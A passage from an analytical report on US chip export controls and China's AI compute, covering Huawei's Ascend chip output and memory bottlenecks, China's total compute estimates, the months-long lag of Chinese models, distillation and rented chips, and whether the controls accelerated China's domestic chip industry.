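In 2026, 73 × 2.7 gives about 197. In 2028, 11 × 9 gives about 99. Huawei would then make about 1 million H100e a year, against nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

The 200-fold gap is much larger than the 25-fold gap in actual output because it counts only chips with Chinese HBM, which leaves out most of what Huawei sells. It understates what Huawei could make with Chinese parts in general. If CXMT makes the memory for all the 950PRs, these and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM come to about 500,000 H100e, and the gap is about 46-fold. But the 950PR is poor at decode, so 950PR and 950DT output are not interchangeable.

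Both factors for 2028 are uncertain. The first assumes that CXMT's yields improve and that it raises its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, with Huawei taking about two-thirds of the output. If CXMT's yield stayed at 25% instead of reaching SK Hynix's 70%, it would get only about a third as much memory from the same wafers.

The second factor depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in its planned Rubin Ultra chip, and Nvidia hasn't announced its decision. Early reports gave the chip 1 TB, but Epoch AI assumes 256 GB because Nvidia is reportedly considering versions with much less memory to cope with its own shortage. Less memory in each chip means more compute per gigabyte. If Nvidia went back to 1 TB, it could build far fewer chips from the same memory supply, and the 100-fold gap might shrink by half or more. Huawei could also put less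 memory in each chip to build more of them, but it would then need many more logic dies, so the bottleneck could move back to SMIC.

If the two factors change as Epoch AI expects, the controls on memory will matter most in the next year or two. After that, the controls on lithography machines will hurt Huawei more, because they keep its logic dies weak.

More memory would not close the gap with Nvidia by itself. Epoch AI estimated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes roughly 12 to 18 million H100e that year. That would be 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

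Such a result would look very different if the goal were to deny China computing power in absolute terms. Twelve million H100e is about half of Nvidia's output for 2026, and enough for 120 clusters the size of the one that could train Grok 4 in a few months. Even the pessimistic projection of 1 million H100e in 2028 would be enough for ten. The controls can therefore hold Huawei to 1% of Nvidia's output and still leave China able to do large training runs, as long as someone gathers the chips into clusters and makes them work.

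### Connecting thousands of weaker chips

Huawei mainly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system after the CloudMatrix 384 is the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 Ascend 950s, and it plans one with 15,488 Ascend 960s. Xu concedes that a single Ascend can't match an Nvidia chip, but he says the SuperPoDs are the most powerful systems in the world and will remain so "for years to come", according to IEEE ComSoc, the blog of an engineers' association.

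A SuperPoD of 8,192 chips has a peak of about 4,100 H100 equivalents, the same as 25 Nvidia racks of 72 B300s each. Nvidia can sell a customer 25 racks, so the claim is about how well the chips inside one system work together.

In Nvidia's rack, any chip can send data to any other at up to 0.9 terabytes a second, even when all 72 are sending at once. Traffic between racks is nine times slower, so software has to keep the heaviest communication inside each rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix has the same kind of uniform network, at 0.4 terabytes a second for each chip, but Huawei can't extend it to the 8,192 chips of the SuperPoD. Those are arranged in levels, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a group of 1,024, and eight groups in all. Each chip can send about 1 terabyte a second into the network, but data for a distant chip passes through links shared with many others and may arrive much more slowly.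 Huawei has not published how much data can cross from one half of the system to the other, which would show how severe this slowdown is.

This design suits "mixtures of experts", a type of model that contains many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each word. Many recent models are of this type. Spreading the parts over thousands of chips lets each chip hold less, and the chips mostly exchange tiny messages. Huawei says that 96% of these messages are two bytes long, so the speed of each link matters less than how quickly a chip can send and receive them.

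A SuperPoD has a hundred times as many chips as Nvidia's 72-chip rack, so it has more parts that can fail, and Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even the rack. A SuperPoD also uses a great deal of electricity. Huawei can't make many of them. If it used every 950DT in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, it would have 39. Under McGuire's most generous assumptions, it could have about 600 by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 Nvidia racks.

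About 24 SuperPoDs would match the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. Nobody has yet shown publicly that this many SuperPoDs can train a frontier model together.

### CANN and CUDA

How much of a chip's peak speed developers reach depends heavily on software. SemiAnalysis tested one Nvidia system with two different programs for serving answers, and each chip produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of words) a second with one and 9,228 with the other. That nearly fivefold difference is larger than the gap in 8-bit arithmetic speed between an Ascend 950 and a B300.

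Nvidia's software platform is CUDA, and Huawei's equivalent is CANN, first released in 2018. CUDA is ahead largely because the leading AI companies have used it for years, and Nvidia fixes the faults they find and adjusts its next chip in response. The best-known sign of how far behind CANN was is DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site.

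Earlier Ascends were hard to program partly because they applied each instruction to a whole row of numbers, which makes good use of the silicon but forces programmers to arrange their data to fit. Nvidia's chips let a programmer write instructions for a single item, and the hardware runs thousands of copies at once. The Ascend 950 supports both methods. Huawei gave up some of its scarce die area to add the second, which suggests that it regards software as a serious obstacle.

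Huawei has also published the source code of much of CANN, connected it to popular tools such as PyTorch, and offered developers access to tens of thousands of its chips. Chinese developers have a strong reason to find and fix CANN's faults because they can't get enough Nvidia chips. They also tend to publish their models, so Huawei can see early what future chips will need to do. Epoch AI thinks this could raise the chips' real performance faster than their specifications suggest. But it still puts CANN years behind CUDA and finds that Chinese laboratories choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

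Software cannot push a chip past its peak speed, so it helps most where that peak is not far behind Nvidia's. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* calculates that a developer needs 4.5 to 5.1 Ascend 950s to replace one Nvidia Blackwell chip. It considers Huawei more competitive at inference, where memory is often the limit.

### LogicFolding

SMIC can't shrink transistors as fast as TSMC, so Huawei plans to stack them. Its LogicFolding design places one logic die on top of another, and the two work as a single circuit. In May 2026 He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor division, said the company expected this approach to match the performance of 1.4 nm chips by 2031, according to Caixin's *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026).

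Stacking puts more transistors above each square millimetre. It also saves time and power by shortening some of the wires, since a signal can go to the layer above instead of crossing the die. The solder bumps that connect the layers of an HBM stack are too large and too far apart for this kind of stacking, so Huawei needs hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of the two dies directly.

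Huawei is trying folding first in its phone processors. It reports that the folded 2026 Kirin has 54% more transistors per square millimetre, uses 41% less power and runs 13% faster. The chip can't deliver the full power saving and the extra speed at once, because Huawei measured the saving with the chip slowed down and the speed at full voltage. Huawei folded only the most critical parts, even though the chip is small.

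AI chips are much harder to fold than phone chips because both layers must work and larger dies are more likely to have defects. At the 70% yield that Epoch AI assumes for a Kirin die, about half of pairs would work. At the same defect density, about 12% of pairs would work for the Ascend 950's 400 mm² dies and about 1.4% for 800 mm² dies, before losses in bonding. Heat is also a problem, since a phone processor gives off perhaps 10 watts and an AI chip gives off hundreds.

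Huawei therefore doesn't plan to fold an Ascend until the 990, in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation, which should arrive in 2028, will reportedly stack logic dies too, and will use TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI estimates that two such layers would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 137 million for the unfolded Ascend of the same year. Even if Huawei reaches the density of a 1.4 nm chip in 2031, Epoch AI expects its chip to use more power, have lower yields and cost more, because the transistors will still be of the 5 nm class.

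The export controls do little to stop the first stage of this plan. They don't cover most of the machines that bond two wafers or dies, and China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of such machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. The controls cover some of the tools that drill and fill the vertical connections through a die. Huawei would need these tools for three or more layers, and Epoch AI thinks that matching 1.4 nm will take at least three.

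## China's total AI computing power and what scarcity did to its models

Chinese companies get AI computing power from legal imports, smuggling, Chinese-designed chips and rentals abroad. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that these sources totaled about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval from 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

| Source | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
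| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips of Chinese design | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Total inside China | about 1.8 million | |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Nearly half of the legal compute came from H20s. Another third, roughly 155,000 H100e, came from A800s and H800s, which Nvidia could sell freely for about a year because they met the link-speed limit in the first chip rule. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the compute from Chinese-designed chips, although many of its Ascends contain TSMC dies and Korean memory.

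The legal figure is the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD publish their sales. The rental figure is the least reliable. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their computing power serves Chinese customers, and none would answer.

A day later, a second ChinaTalk writer published an estimate based on what people in China do with AI. He calculated that serving users takes about 237,000 H100e running non-stop. He assumed that the chips set up for this work are busy 55% of the time, added 128,000 H100e for training, and supposed that only a fifth of the country's chips are in use at any moment:

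(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The match between the two estimates is only weak evidence that they are right, because the last step guesses the share of chips in use. The writer considered 10% to 30% plausible, which would give anything from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. It would also be odd for a country to have four-fifths of its chips in reserve, in transit or between jobs while its developers complain of a severe shortage. Perhaps the idle chips belong to many owners who can't easily pool them.

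By November ChinaTalk had built a new model of China's compute. Its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rentals make up roughly a fifth of the total, down from more than a third in April, and amount to about 1.2 million H100e in clusters large enough for frontier training. Together these figures imply a total of around 6 million H100e. Some of the increase since April is real, because Huawei kept producing chips and Washington authorised sales of H200s. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 to use for AI, according to *China’s AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that writes about AI risk. These cards are meant for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits. The rest of the increase probably comes from the change of model, and ChinaTalk calls its new numbers illustrative.

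### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. It combined customs records from around the world with estimates of domestic production, so the shares describe where chips are, regardless of who owns or uses them. China's share therefore excludes servers that ByteDance rents in Malaysia, but probably includes smuggled servers if Chinese customs recorded their arrival.

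The American share of each year's new compute was 60% to 63% from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data. China received 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip had about half the computing power of the world average.

Other estimates of China's share range from 5% to 14%, mostly because they count different chips.

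| Estimate | China's share | Smuggled chips | Chips rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025 | just over 5% | left out | left out |
| Epoch AI, located in China, 2022 to mid-2026 | about 10% | probably some | left out |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | about 14% | included | included |

The 5% comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips. ChinaTalk's estimates for legal imports and Huawei chips add up to about 6% of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates for the world. Adding smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese makers raises the share to 9%, and adding rented chips raises it to 14%. The estimates therefore agree fairly well, and the main uncertainty is how many chips Chinese companies smuggle and rent.

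### Why official totals differ

Chinese officials usually count compute in exaflops, each a billion billion operations a second. A reader of ChinaTalk's April estimate pointed to a government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. The reader didn't say whether that figure was for 8-bit, 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and at least twice as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 32-bit ones. The total could therefore equal 800,000 H100s if measured at 8-bit, 1.6 million at 16-bit, or more than 3 million at 32-bit. The 16-bit reading is the closest to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100 equivalents for chips inside China.

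*More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a paper from an Estonian defence think tank, reports a national target of 300 exaflops for 2025, measured in 32-bit operations. This figure is about a fifth of the total officials later claimed, but the real gap may be much smaller, because many AI chips do 32-bit arithmetic at far less than half their 16-bit speed. Their designers gave most of the silicon to shorter numbers. The target also covers all of China's computing, presumably including ordinary data centres and supercomputers.

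Official totals probably leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and may include some that nobody is using, so they are a poor guide to how much computing power Chinese AI developers have.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Outsiders know much less about the size of China's clusters than about its total number of chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems. Outsiders have closely studied Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

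Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's computing power at 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in August 2026, with Ascend 910B and 910C chips drawing 170 megawatts. Epoch AI estimated this from the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips available at the time. Satellite pictures show when each building was finished, and colour smears over the cooling towers show when the fans were turning. The first building was running by June 2025 with about 19,000 H100e, and two more followed in May and August 2026. Epoch AI expects 104,000 H100e by the end of 2026 and 141,000 by early 2028.

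Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Colossus 2 must therefore have roughly 1.2 million H100e, about as much as all the large clusters that Chinese companies rent abroad combined.

Horinger is still a big site in absolute terms. At peak speed, its chips could perform all the operations of Grok 4's training run in about ten weeks. Huawei reached about 30% of peak speed when it trained one of its own models on some 6,000 Ascends. At that rate, the run would take about eight months without breakdowns. A developer could probably train a model of that size at Horinger, but American developers would have moved on to newer models by the time it was finished.

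### How far behind the models are

Chinese models are much less far behind American ones than the difference in computing power alone would suggest. The most common measure of the lag uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and calculates how long ago the best American model reached that level. Between 2023 and December 2025 the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

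A later Epoch AI analysis, covering January to May 2026, compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, so this is a reasonable stand-in for comparing Chinese and US models. Open models lagged by an average of four months if they count as having caught up once the difference in scores could be due to chance. If they must score higher, the lag is six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, about five months earlier.

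| Measure | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models on many tests | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed models on the same index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Institute for Progress, late 2026 | Chinese and American models on the same index | about 6.5 months |
| Arena, March 2026 | Which of two answers people prefer | 39 rating points |
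| Joint US–UK assessment, 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models on cyber tasks | "significantly below" |

The last two rows come from *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a market-news article that summarises other people's research. It gives the Arena difference as 2.7%, which is hard to interpret because a rating has no natural zero. On the usual scale, a 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, which most of them would barely notice.

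The cyber assessment measures a much narrower skill than the others, and Heffernan gives no lag in months. The result fits Epoch AI's warning that its index probably understates the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which their developers may be tuning them for. The index also can't include some of the strongest American models, which their companies keep to themselves.

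### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek, the best-known test of whether Chinese developers can do without American chips, trained its models on Nvidia chips, as Blablová and Rahman point out. Many people still concluded that export controls had failed after its reasoning model R1 came close to OpenAI's best in January 2025 and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day. Of the 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 that Blablová and Rahman looked at, more than 90% were trained on Western hardware.

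According to press reports, DeepSeek failed to train R2, the successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips. If the reports are accurate, Huawei's problem in 2025 was more than a shortage of chips.

In April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of V4, which it said was optimised for Ascend chips. Huawei said its Ascend 950 systems would support the model. Reuters later reported that some of the training had used Ascends, but training has several stages. In pre-training, by far the most demanding, the model learns from trillions of words. In post-training, developers improve that model, largely by having it produce many answers and scoring them. Chips spend most of this stage running the model, so the work resembles inference. Huawei didn't specify which stage its chips had handled.

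In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions in private, and a transcript appeared online. In it, Liang reportedly says that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considers equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek paused its next fundraising round because Liang was frustrated that the discussion had become public, which suggests that the transcript is at least partly genuine.

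Tech Buzz China tested that ratio and found that it depends on the work:

| Nvidia GB300 compared with Ascend 950DT | Advantage per chip |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2× |
| Delivered inference | 2.9× to 3.3× |
| Raw arithmetic | about 5× |
| Delivered training | 8× to 10× |

Liang's ratio of four to one is therefore reasonable for serving users but much too favourable to Huawei for pre-training. Tech Buzz China calculates that 16,000 Ascends could handle much of DeepSeek's post-training as well as its current traffic, which it estimates at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. It found no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips.

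The best evidence that pre-training on Chinese chips is possible comes from Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company. Meituan says it trained a model called LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators without ever having to go back to an earlier version. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. A standard approximation gives the compute needed for the final run:

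6 × 48 billion parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about a fiftieth of Grok 4's training run. Tech Buzz China estimates that 50,000 chips like the Ascend 910B could have done it in about 33 days. Meituan's account is plausible, but nobody outside the company can verify it, and Meituan hasn't published how long the run took or how often the chips failed. LongCat ranks well below the leading models. If the account is true, Chinese chips can pre-train a competent large model, which DeepSeek reportedly did not manage with them in 2025.

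Tech Buzz China estimates that training a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips about 49 days. The same number of Nvidia GB300s would take about five days. The final training run may use a fifth or less of a project's total compute because developers test many designs first, and they can test fewer on slow chips.

### Why a large compute gap produces a small model gap

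The size of the US lead over China in AI compute depends on the measure. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The Institute for Progress puts the US advantage in training compute at about 16 times, and 80,000 Hours says the US makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. The training ratio probably matters most for model quality.

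The Institute for Progress calculated that having 16 times as much computing power should put American models about 13 months ahead. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. The measured lead is about half the predicted 13 months, so something must be giving Chinese developers the equivalent of two doublings, or four times as many chips.

#### Efficiency and copying

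Chinese developers get strong results from little compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It scored within two points of GPT-5, which was released five months earlier and took about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as much, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. xAI's Grok 4 used more than 80 times as much as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower, so a model's training compute doesn't determine its score.

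Being short of chips may push developers to find methods that need less compute. But Epoch AI doubts that this closes much of the gap, because American developers have more compute for the experiments that lead to such methods. Chinese and American developers also benefit from copying each other's ideas, but copying takes time. A small academic team needed about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. If Chinese developers mostly copy, a lag of several months is about what one would expect.

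#### Learning from American models

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps developers that are behind much more than those in the lead. Epoch AI's evidence suggests that it can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. It also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's model Claude.

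Distillation has limits. One of the larger distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1 scored 73% on a hard mathematics competition, compared with 80% for R1 itself, but the smallest version scored 29%. Distilled models also tend to know fewer facts, and developers still need large amounts of trial and error to teach a model to reason well across many tasks.

Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, and has also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the message count doesn't show what Alibaba did with the answers. China's embassy called similar accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

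The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half of the gap, an effect equal to having four times as many chips. That agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of "several-fold", but the institute seems to have calculated its figure by subtracting the measured lag from the expected one. If so, the figure also includes the effects of everything else that helps Chinese developers.

#### Rented chips

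The leading Chinese developers also have better hardware than national totals suggest. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, who found that six leading models from four Chinese developers show signs of having been trained on Blackwell chips, which those developers could only have rented or smuggled. Data centres in Johor, Malaysia, and on the Indonesian island of Batam, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. Chinese developers seem able to use distant chips for large training runs, because the data has to make the trip only once. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. ChinaTalk thought in its April estimate that delays on the connection probably ruled out large training runs on distant chips.

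If rentals are a large part of the explanation, the rental rule of November 2026 should widen the model gap. ChinaTalk estimates that for every ten percentage points of rented compute the rule stops, China's frontier compute will be a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. The models might fall behind by less, because their developers could still distil stronger models.

#### Effects still to come

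A model released in 2026 depends on chips its developer obtained months or years earlier, including H800s bought legally in 2023. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the compute gap changed little up to early 2026, which would explain why the lag in models hardly changed either. But the American share of new compute has risen sharply since 2025, and American companies are building data centres with millions of chips. Epoch AI thinks the model gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years and may widen.

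Chinese models measured four to six months behind American ones in early 2026 and about six and a half months behind later in the year, but the methods differ too much to show whether the gap is growing. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said in January 2026 that it might be widening unseen because American companies hold back many of their models.

All of these factors probably contribute. Distillation and rented chips seem to matter most, and both depend on American technology that American companies or officials could try to withhold. The small gap between Chinese and American models is therefore weak evidence that China can do without American chips.

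### Scarcity in serving users

The lag in months compares only the best models each country has released, not how many people a company can serve. Chinese developers describe the shortage most clearly when they talk about serving users. Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much compute. According to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), he said his side was "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand", which took up the vast majority of its compute. OpenAI, by contrast, was putting huge resources into research on the next generation of models.

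Distillation reduces the computing power needed to train a model, but running the model for millions of people still takes chips. Companies that have to choose between serving users and training models therefore do less research. The split might be uneven, with about 431,000 H100e for inference nationwide and 128,000 for training in ChinaTalk's April model.

The speakers at the conference where Lin spoke put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at less than 20%. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and pointed to China's success with electric cars. But he said that Chinese researchers were good at getting the most out of few chips and less willing to take risks on new ideas. A shortage of chips could cause some of that caution, because a failed experiment uses a larger share of the available computing power when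 there is less of it.

China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That gap is consistent with a shortage of computing power, but it has other causes too. Many of the six give their best models away, and Chinese customers may be less willing to pay. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own chips, so the popularity of Chinese models abroad doesn't show that China has plenty of computing power.

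Huawei can relieve the shortage of computing power for inference soonest. Its Ascend chips are only about three times weaker than Nvidia's at inference, and Tech Buzz China estimates that Huawei's 950DT uses about as much electricity per token as Nvidia's GB300. Using Ascend chips to answer users' questions frees Nvidia chips for training.

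## Whether the controls sped up China's own chip industry

Chinese companies that can't get enough Nvidia chips buy Huawei's instead. Those orders are the basis of the most common criticism of the controls, which is that they have backfired: China can make more advanced chips today, or will be able to sooner, than if Washington had never imposed them. Testing this claim means guessing what China would have done without the controls.

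### What would have to be true

The argument that the controls sped up China's chip industry depends on four effects. Buyers who fear losing foreign suppliers order from Chinese ones. These new customers find faults, which the suppliers fix. The government spends more. Companies that used to work separately combine their efforts, as SMIC is doing by licensing its 7 nm processes to Hua Hong on government orders.

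All four are plausible, but they count only to the extent that the controls strengthened them, and together they have to outweigh what the controls took away. Without the controls, SMIC could have bought more American machines and had American engineers service them, and Huawei could have bought Korean memory without middlemen.

The answer also depends on which controls are removed from the comparison. The Dutch government has withheld EUV machines from China since 2019, and US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. If Washington had stopped there, Huawei would still have had to move its chips to SMIC, which was working on its second 7 nm process by early 2020. If Washington had left Huawei alone as well, Huawei would probably still be ordering from TSMC, and China would have more advanced chips designed in China but perhaps fewer made there. The 2020 restrictions on Huawei are therefore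 more likely than the October 2022 rules to have caused SMIC's progress.

### What Chinese suppliers have gained

Chinese suppliers have clearly gained ground. The table's figures for machines come from CSIS, and those for memory come from Geopolitical Monitor. The AI chip figures are Morgan Stanley's, as reported by the Greek news site Reporter.gr.

| Market | Earlier Chinese share | Later Chinese share |
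|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines sold in China | 10–15% before the controls | 35% in 2025 |
| AI chips sold in China | under 50% in 2025 | 86% in 2030 (forecast) |
| Working memory (DRAM) sold worldwide, CXMT alone | about 5% in 2024 | about 8% in late 2025 |

Chinese toolmakers have beaten the 30% target in Made in China 2025, the government's 2015 industrial plan. They supply 40% of the etching and thin-film deposition machines that Chinese factories buy. CSIS thinks the gains probably come mostly from machines for older chips. Chinese chipmakers as a whole supplied about 30% of the chips China used in 2025, far short of the planned 70%.

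Several Chinese companies besides Huawei design AI chips. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E, which it compares to Nvidia's H20, and at least nine Chinese designers have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 chips. In the newsletter article *Two Can Play at That Game*, Jordamøn (2026) puts Huawei's AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025 and an expected $12 billion in 2026, but gives no source.

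Chinese officials have pushed buyers toward domestic suppliers. Beijing has restricted purchases of the H20 and H200, and in 2024 it reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. According to Jordamøn, Shanghai and other cities require state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese suppliers. Joanne Chiang, an analyst at TrendForce, told Electronics360 that companies must now commit to using a minimum share of Chinese machines to get a permit for a chip factory.

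This steering makes the market shares harder to interpret. Official pressure had achieved little before 2022, so it can't be the whole reason that buyers comply now. Fear of losing American supplies probably contributes. Huawei's Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun) concedes that Chinese accelerators are slower than imported ones but says that customers can count on getting them, according to ServerNews. Washington's reversals over the H20 made that argument more persuasive.

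There is also some evidence of useful feedback. Huawei says it has shipped more than 1,000 of its large AI systems to over 370 customers. DeepSeek has worked with Huawei's chips for more than a year and recently published software that should make them easier for other developers to use. Huawei's chip division says software was the main obstacle to adopting its Ascend chips and that this has changed in the past 18 months. The division has an obvious interest in saying so, but other developers can at least try DeepSeek's tools.

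### A larger share of a smaller market

A rising market share can come from selling more or from competitors selling less:

Chinese share = Chinese firms' sales ÷ (Chinese firms' sales + foreign firms' sales)

Suppose Chinese firms sell 1 million AI chips a year and foreign firms sell 1.5 million. The Chinese share is 40%. If foreign sales then fall to 160,000, the Chinese share rises to 86%, even though Chinese factories make no more chips than before.

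Xu says that, by Huawei's data, Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but much of this change happened because Nvidia had almost stopped selling there. In the quarter when Nvidia shipped its first small batches of H200s to China, they brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. Huawei already can't meet Chinese demand, so more captive customers can't immediately increase its output. The added demand raises prices instead, as it did in 2026, and the profits can pay for expansion later.

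But output has grown too. Huawei's sales of AI chips in the first half of 2026 were almost twice those of a year earlier. Morgan Stanley's forecast also implies much more production. It expects a $67 billion market in 2030, and 86% of that is about $58 billion, nearly five times Jordamøn's figure for Huawei's 2026 revenue. Higher prices could account for some of the increase.

Chinese toolmakers' gains in market share are better evidence of growth than the chip designers' gains, because the market for chipmaking machines in China was expanding. Even in a market of constant size, going from about 12% to 35% would have nearly tripled the toolmakers' sales. American toolmakers told CSIS that their own sales in China were still rising in many cases, but by much less than if Chinese factories weren't replacing American equipment.

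### Plans older than the controls

The chip fund that Beijing set up in 2014 put about $20 billion into the industry in its first phase and $28 billion in a second phase that began in 2019, according to *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre. A third phase of $47.5 billion followed in May 2024, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*.

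The fund's third phase is the largest, and Beijing launched it after the controls, so it could be a response to them. But it also came on schedule, five years after the second. If it had been 40% larger than the second, the same increase as last time, it would have been about $39 billion, some $8 billion less than it was. This suggests that most of the money would have come without the controls, although one earlier increase is a weak basis for a trend and the fund is only part of the estimated $150 billion of public money since 2014. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) found that China's chip subsidies were substantial but not exceptional for the size of its market, so they don't need an unusual explanation.

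CXMT shows the same continuity. The state helped set it up in 2017 with 24 billion yuan, and several levels of government have since invested an estimated 220 billion. It finished its own memory factory in 2020, and by 2025 it was processing 270,000 wafers a month, 13 times as many as in 2020. Washington never put CXMT on the Entity List, so the company could keep buying many foreign machines. Its growth is therefore weak evidence of how companies respond to being cut off, though it may indicate how more of the industry would have grown if Washington hadn't cut it off.

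China's total chip production is weak evidence either way. It fell by 9.8% in 2022, which CSIS links to the controls, but the main rules took effect only in October. In 2023 China's share of world chip output rose by up to 18 percentage points in the TechInsights data that Bonnet and colleagues use. They attribute the rise to new factories funded by long-standing industrial policy. Their data also don't separate advanced chips from ordinary ones, which the controls mostly did not restrict.

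### What studies of firms have found

The best evidence that export controls encourage innovation comes from an older US rule. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to restrict exports to China of 77 categories of goods with military uses. It dropped 18 of them after companies objected, and the rule took effect in 2007 for the other 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had been importing the restricted goods with firms that had imported only goods the bureau dropped.

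Imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Total imports of these goods fell by 55.4%, so firms did not fully replace the American products with other foreign ones. The affected firms spent 49.1% more on research and applied for 41.3% more patents. Their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled patent applications in the technologies concerned.

The comparison is clever, but the bureau didn't choose the 18 goods at random. It considered their military value, how much American firms sold, and whether other countries sold them too. Chinese military spending was rising, so firms that imported militarily useful goods may have had reasons besides the controls to do more research. Liu and colleagues allowed for each firm's earlier growth and patenting, which reduces this problem without removing it. Patents also don't measure production, since a firm can learn a lot about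 etching without being able to build an etching machine that works all day in a factory.

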